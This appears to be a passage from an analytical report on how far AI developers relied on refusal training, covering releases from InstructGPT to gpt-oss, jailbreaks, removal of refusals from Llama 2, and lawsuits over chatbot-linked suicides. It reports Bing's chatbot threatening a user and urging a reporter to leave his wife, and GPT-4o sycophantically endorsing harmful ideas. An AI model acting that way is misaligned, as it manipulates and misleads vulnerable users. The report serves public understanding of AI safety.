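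InstructGPT, the first OpenAI product to use RLHF, became the default model on the same interface in January 2022. Ouyang and colleagues found that it made things up 21 percent of the time on tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. On a test of common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

The effect on toxicity was smaller. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT gave about 25 percent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3, but without that instruction it was no better. Tests of bias showed no improvement.

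The training improved the product and used less than 2 percent as much computing power as pretraining, but OpenAI didn't treat it as sufficient protection. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI promised to keep reviewing applications, filtering unsafe answers and monitoring for misuse. It also called reliable refusal an open research problem.

### Chatbots for the general public

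In November 2022 Meta released a public web demo of Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts but not with RLHF. Users soon got it to write confident nonsense, some of it bigoted, and Meta withdrew the demo within days. About two weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF and had a filter for some unsafe content. People found jailbreaks almost immediately, but ChatGPT stayed online.

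Narayanan and colleagues contrast the launches of Galactica and ChatGPT to show how much RLHF had achieved. The comparison is only suggestive, because the launches differed in other ways. Meta had presented Galactica as an aid to science, which made its fabrications more damaging, and ChatGPT had a filter as well as RLHF.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, launched in February 2023 on an early version of GPT-4, showed that a company can get safety training wrong. In long conversations, it threatened one user and urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife for it. Within days, Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges. It chose this system-level safeguard because it was much faster than retraining the model.

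OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an addition to RLHF called a rule-based reward model. A copy of GPT-4 uses a written rubric to classify each answer, for example as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. The model being trained earns extra reward for properly refusing harmful requests and for not refusing prompts known to be harmless.

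The report gives these results:

| Measure | GPT-4 compared with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| Answers requests for disallowed content | 82% less often |
| Handles sensitive requests, such as those about self-harm, according to policy | 29% more often |
| Produces toxic text on a standard set of prompts | 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% |

These figures compare two different models, so they are not a before-and-after test of safety training. For GPT-4, the evidence on refusals consists of sample answers. An early version gave a general overview of how to make a bomb, and the launch version refused. The launch version also suggested places to find cheap cigarettes, which the early version had refused to do.

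OpenAI wrote that jailbreaks remained possible, so monitoring still mattered. Independent tests support that caution. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 33 system prompts (instructions that set up a conversation) written by the researchers, many of them designed to mislead the models. Both models were far less toxic than GPT-3 under ordinary conditions, but some of the misleading prompts raised the measured probability of toxic output to 100 percent.

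### From Llama 2 to gpt-oss

Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023. It had trained the chat versions with RLHF, but it also published the pretrained versions, which had not been trained to refuse requests. Critics feared that people would remove the refusals from the chat versions. Later that year, Gade, Lermen and colleagues did this to one chat version for less than $200, as they describe in *BadLlama*. Meta released Llama 3 in much the same way in 2024, with a filter that people running the model could choose to use. The licence terms prohibited many harmful uses, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them on private copies.

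DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. The company had trained R1 to be harmless as well as helpful, but the training was easy to defeat. When researchers at Cisco tried an automated jailbreak on 50 harmful prompts, R1 blocked none. The US government's CAISI later reported that an updated R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models.

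In April 2025, safety training itself went wrong at OpenAI when an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, including harmful ones. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but its scores were good and OpenAI had no pre-launch test specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within four days, which it could do because it hosted the model.

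In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. xAI blamed new instructions in the software around the model, which had encouraged it to offend people and echo the tone of users' posts. Safety training hadn't made the model robust to its own operator's instructions.

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, after a study in which it retrained the model to be dangerous. It feared that criminals would do the same. Later that month, the security company ESET reported finding ransomware that used gpt-oss to write its attack scripts. The ransomware turned out to be a research prototype from New York University.

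### Which releases relied on training

| Release | Safety training | Other protection | Did it rely mainly on training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | None | Staged release | No |
| GPT-3 (2020) | None | Review of uses, quotas, monitoring | No |
| InstructGPT (January 2022) | RLHF, mostly for helpfulness | Review of uses, filters, monitoring | No |
| Galactica (November 2022) | No RLHF | Meta could withdraw the demonstration | No |
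| ChatGPT (November 2022) | RLHF | Filter, control of accounts | Partly |
| Bing (February 2023) | Some, details unpublished | Limits on conversations, added after launch | Partly |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | RLHF with rule-based rewards | Monitoring, control of accounts | No |
| Llama 2 and 3 (2023–24) | RLHF for the chat versions | Licence terms, optional filter | **Yes**, for the chat versions |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Almost none for downloaded copies | **Yes**, for downloaded copies |
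| GPT-4o update (April 2025) | RLHF that included users' ratings | Monitoring, ability to reverse the update | No |
| Grok on X (July 2025) | Some, details unpublished | Moderation by X | No |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Filtered data, refusal training | Almost none for downloaded copies | **Yes**, for lesser harms |

Developers relied mainly on safety training only for open-weight releases from 2023 onwards, and even then they didn't clearly rely on it to prevent catastrophe. OpenAI argued that gpt-oss was too weak to cause severe harm even without refusals. Meta reported that, in trials, its largest Llama 3 model did not significantly help people carry out cyberattacks or plan biological or chemical attacks. The record therefore contains almost no case in which refusals were the public's only protection from a model known to be dangerous.

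### Disasters that didn't happen and crimes that did

No publicly known incident involving these models comes near the scale of catastrophe defined in California's SB 53. One of the nearest cases was a vehicle explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, which injured seven people. Police said the man responsible had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI replied that the model had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings. In another case later that year, the state-sponsored group GTG-1002 misused a hosted model, with no reported damage on that scale.

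Generative AI has, however, been used in ordinary crime. The FBI warned in December 2024 that criminals were using AI-generated text, images and voices to commit fraud on a larger scale and make it more believable. In 2023, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude images of more than 20 girls, some as young as 11, and shared them.

Much of the image abuse has involved models with published weights. Stability AI planned to release Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, starting with a hosted version, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In one month of 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images on a single forum for child abuse material and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal.

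These harms were frequent enough to be noticed without reaching the scale of a catastrophe, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the fraud would have happened anyway. The best-documented cases also involve images and voices, so they are weaker evidence about what refusals in a text model can prevent.

### Harms that came to light late

The main early fears about language models were about people who meant harm, but some of the most serious allegations since then involve people who went to a chatbot for company or advice.

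OpenAI had warned of part of this danger in the report it released with GPT-4. It said that users might come to trust the model too much and pay less attention to its cautions over time, and that the problem would probably grow as the model became more capable and more widely used. Ouyang and colleagues had noted in the InstructGPT paper that a business might want a model that keeps users on its platform as long as possible, which isn't necessarily what the users want. Both remarks got far less attention than disinformation did.

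The first widely reported lawsuit concerned Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in October 2024, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Character.AI later stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Court filings in January 2026 showed that the two companies had agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court will decide whether her claims were true.

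In August 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims of wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Fortune (2025) reported that the family alleges OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but didn't end them, because the company put engagement before safety.

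OpenAI denies causing the teenager's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also says he told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts and other risk factors years before he started using it. OpenAI has also argued that any harm resulted from his misuse of the product.

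On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that parts of a model's safety training can degrade in long conversations. The model might refer someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that breaks its rules. Single-question tests would not detect this problem, although long conversations with the Bing chatbot had already gone badly wrong in 2023.

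More cases followed:

- In December 2025, 42 US attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" answers, citing at least six deaths in which chatbots were allegedly involved. By then people had filed seven further suits against OpenAI in California, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.
- In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit to proceed over a man who killed his mother and himself in Connecticut, as reported in Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). His estate claims that ChatGPT drove him to it. The ruling concerned an overlap with another lawsuit, not whether the claim is true.
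- In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued over advice that they say led her to stop her medication and hide this from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports their argument that OpenAI's rules set a firm limit on reproducing copyrighted text but a weaker one on medical advice.
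- The same month, eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and that the company misled the public about its safety testing. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*.

The allegations against OpenAI had not been established in court by mid-October 2026, when it faced dozens of private suits, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Some of the allegations may prove weak. For example, Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes a man who claims that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, although prosecutors had already dropped their case against her for insufficient evidence.

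Many of these claims concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated as only a "medium" risk under its safety framework. The company launched it in May 2024 and removed it from the consumer app in February 2026. A model with a defect in how it treats vulnerable people can evidently stay in use for well over a year while its developer and the courts work out how much harm the defect does. If the Raines' allegation is right, safety training combined with a detector isn't enough either, unless the developer acts on what the detector finds.

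### What a clean record can show

Statisticians have a simple way to judge how reassuring it is that something hasn't happened, known as the rule of three. Count one model on public release for one year as a model-year, and suppose there have been 100 model-years without a catastrophe. If each carried an independent chance *p* of a catastrophe, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. To find the highest *p* that the record doesn't make implausible, set this equal to 5 percent:

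$$(1-p)^{100}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.03$$

The 95 percent upper bound is therefore about 3 percent per model-year. For *n* clean model-years it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The true rate could be anywhere from zero to that bound. With 50 models on release at once, a rate of 3 percent per model per year would mean an average of one and a half catastrophes a year. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe.

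The same record affects different prior beliefs very differently:

| Supposed chance of catastrophe per model-year | Chance of 100 clean model-years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

Given the clean record, an estimate of one catastrophe per ten model-years was almost certainly too high, but the record is only weak evidence against a rate of 1 percent. A clean record is only about two and a half times as likely at 0.1 percent as at 1 percent, although that tenfold difference in risk could easily determine whether a developer should add a filter.

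### Why 100 model-years may count for less

The rule assumes that every model-year carries the same risk. GPT-2 could barely keep to a subject for a page, so its years on release say almost nothing about a model that can troubleshoot laboratory work. If only 10 of the 100 model-years came from models comparable to a new one, the upper bound for the new model would be 26 percent. (The shortcut of 3/*n* gives 30 percent, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

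The record also reflects the effect of other safeguards. OpenAI stopped hundreds of attempts to misuse GPT-3, and nobody knows what would have happened if it hadn't. A developer therefore can't use the clean record of monitored models as evidence that monitoring is unnecessary. Experience with open-weight models is much more relevant to that question, but there are fewer years of it.

Some harm goes unreported, or nobody traces it to a model. People would notice a catastrophe but might not learn that a chatbot had helped the person who caused it, especially if that person ran a downloaded copy, which leaves no records with the developer. If *d* is the chance that investigators would trace a catastrophe to a model, the upper bound becomes about 3/(*n* × *d*). With *d* at one half, 100 clean model-years give a bound of 6 percent instead of 3.

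An attack that takes two years to prepare also can't yet have happened with a model released last year, even if the model has already helped with the preparation. Because developers have released models at an increasing pace, recent model-years make up much of the total. If 60 of the 100 model-years fell within the past two years, only 40 would count as evidence about such attacks, and the bound would rise to about 7 percent.

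These corrections all weaken the evidence of safety, but they don't show that any model was dangerous. A sceptic could use them to explain away a clean record of any length. To avoid that, people who expect serious harm should say in advance which models they expect to cause it and roughly when.

### Premature warnings or weaker models

On one reading, the record shows that people who warn about new models have repeatedly been wrong. OpenAI held back GPT-2 for fear of fake news and impersonation, and little visible misuse followed. Academics feared that GPT-3 would spread disinformation before an election, but OpenAI mostly reported other kinds of misuse. Critics expected published weights to give everyone access to dangerous knowledge, but people have run Llama models that don't refuse requests since 2023 with no known catastrophe. Another drawback of the warnings was that researchers and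 writers waited nine months for the full GPT-2, when people were already using smaller versions to correct grammar and complete code.

Defenders of this reading can add that the warnings don't seem to be the reason the predicted harm didn't occur. The students' copy of GPT-2 was free to download, and so were the pretrained Llama models, which had no refusal training. If those models had been as dangerous as people feared, little would have stopped misusers from doing harm with them.

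On the other reading, the record covers models much weaker than those developers now release. The warnings were early, but models later gained the abilities they described. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI applied stricter safeguards to some models because they could no longer rule out that those models would give serious help with biological weapons, and since then models have become far better at hacking. An approach that was harmless with GPT-2 could fail badly with a model that finds unknown software flaws by itself.

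Each of the two readings is right about a different set of models. If a new model is no more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, and people will use it in similar ways, years of experience suggest that it won't cause a catastrophe, even if its refusals fail. That experience is much weaker evidence about a model near the frontier. Even Narayanan and colleagues, who called the alarm over failures of alignment misguided, advise against relying on alignment at all to prevent catastrophes unless there is a fundamental breakthrough.

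Neither reading explains the lawsuits well. They concern a model that was never on the list of dangerous models, and users who mostly weren't trying to get past its refusals. If a developer cites the absence of catastrophes to justify releasing a similar chatbot with no protection beyond its training, the developer is still responsible for how that chatbot responds to a lonely or distressed person after several hundred messages.
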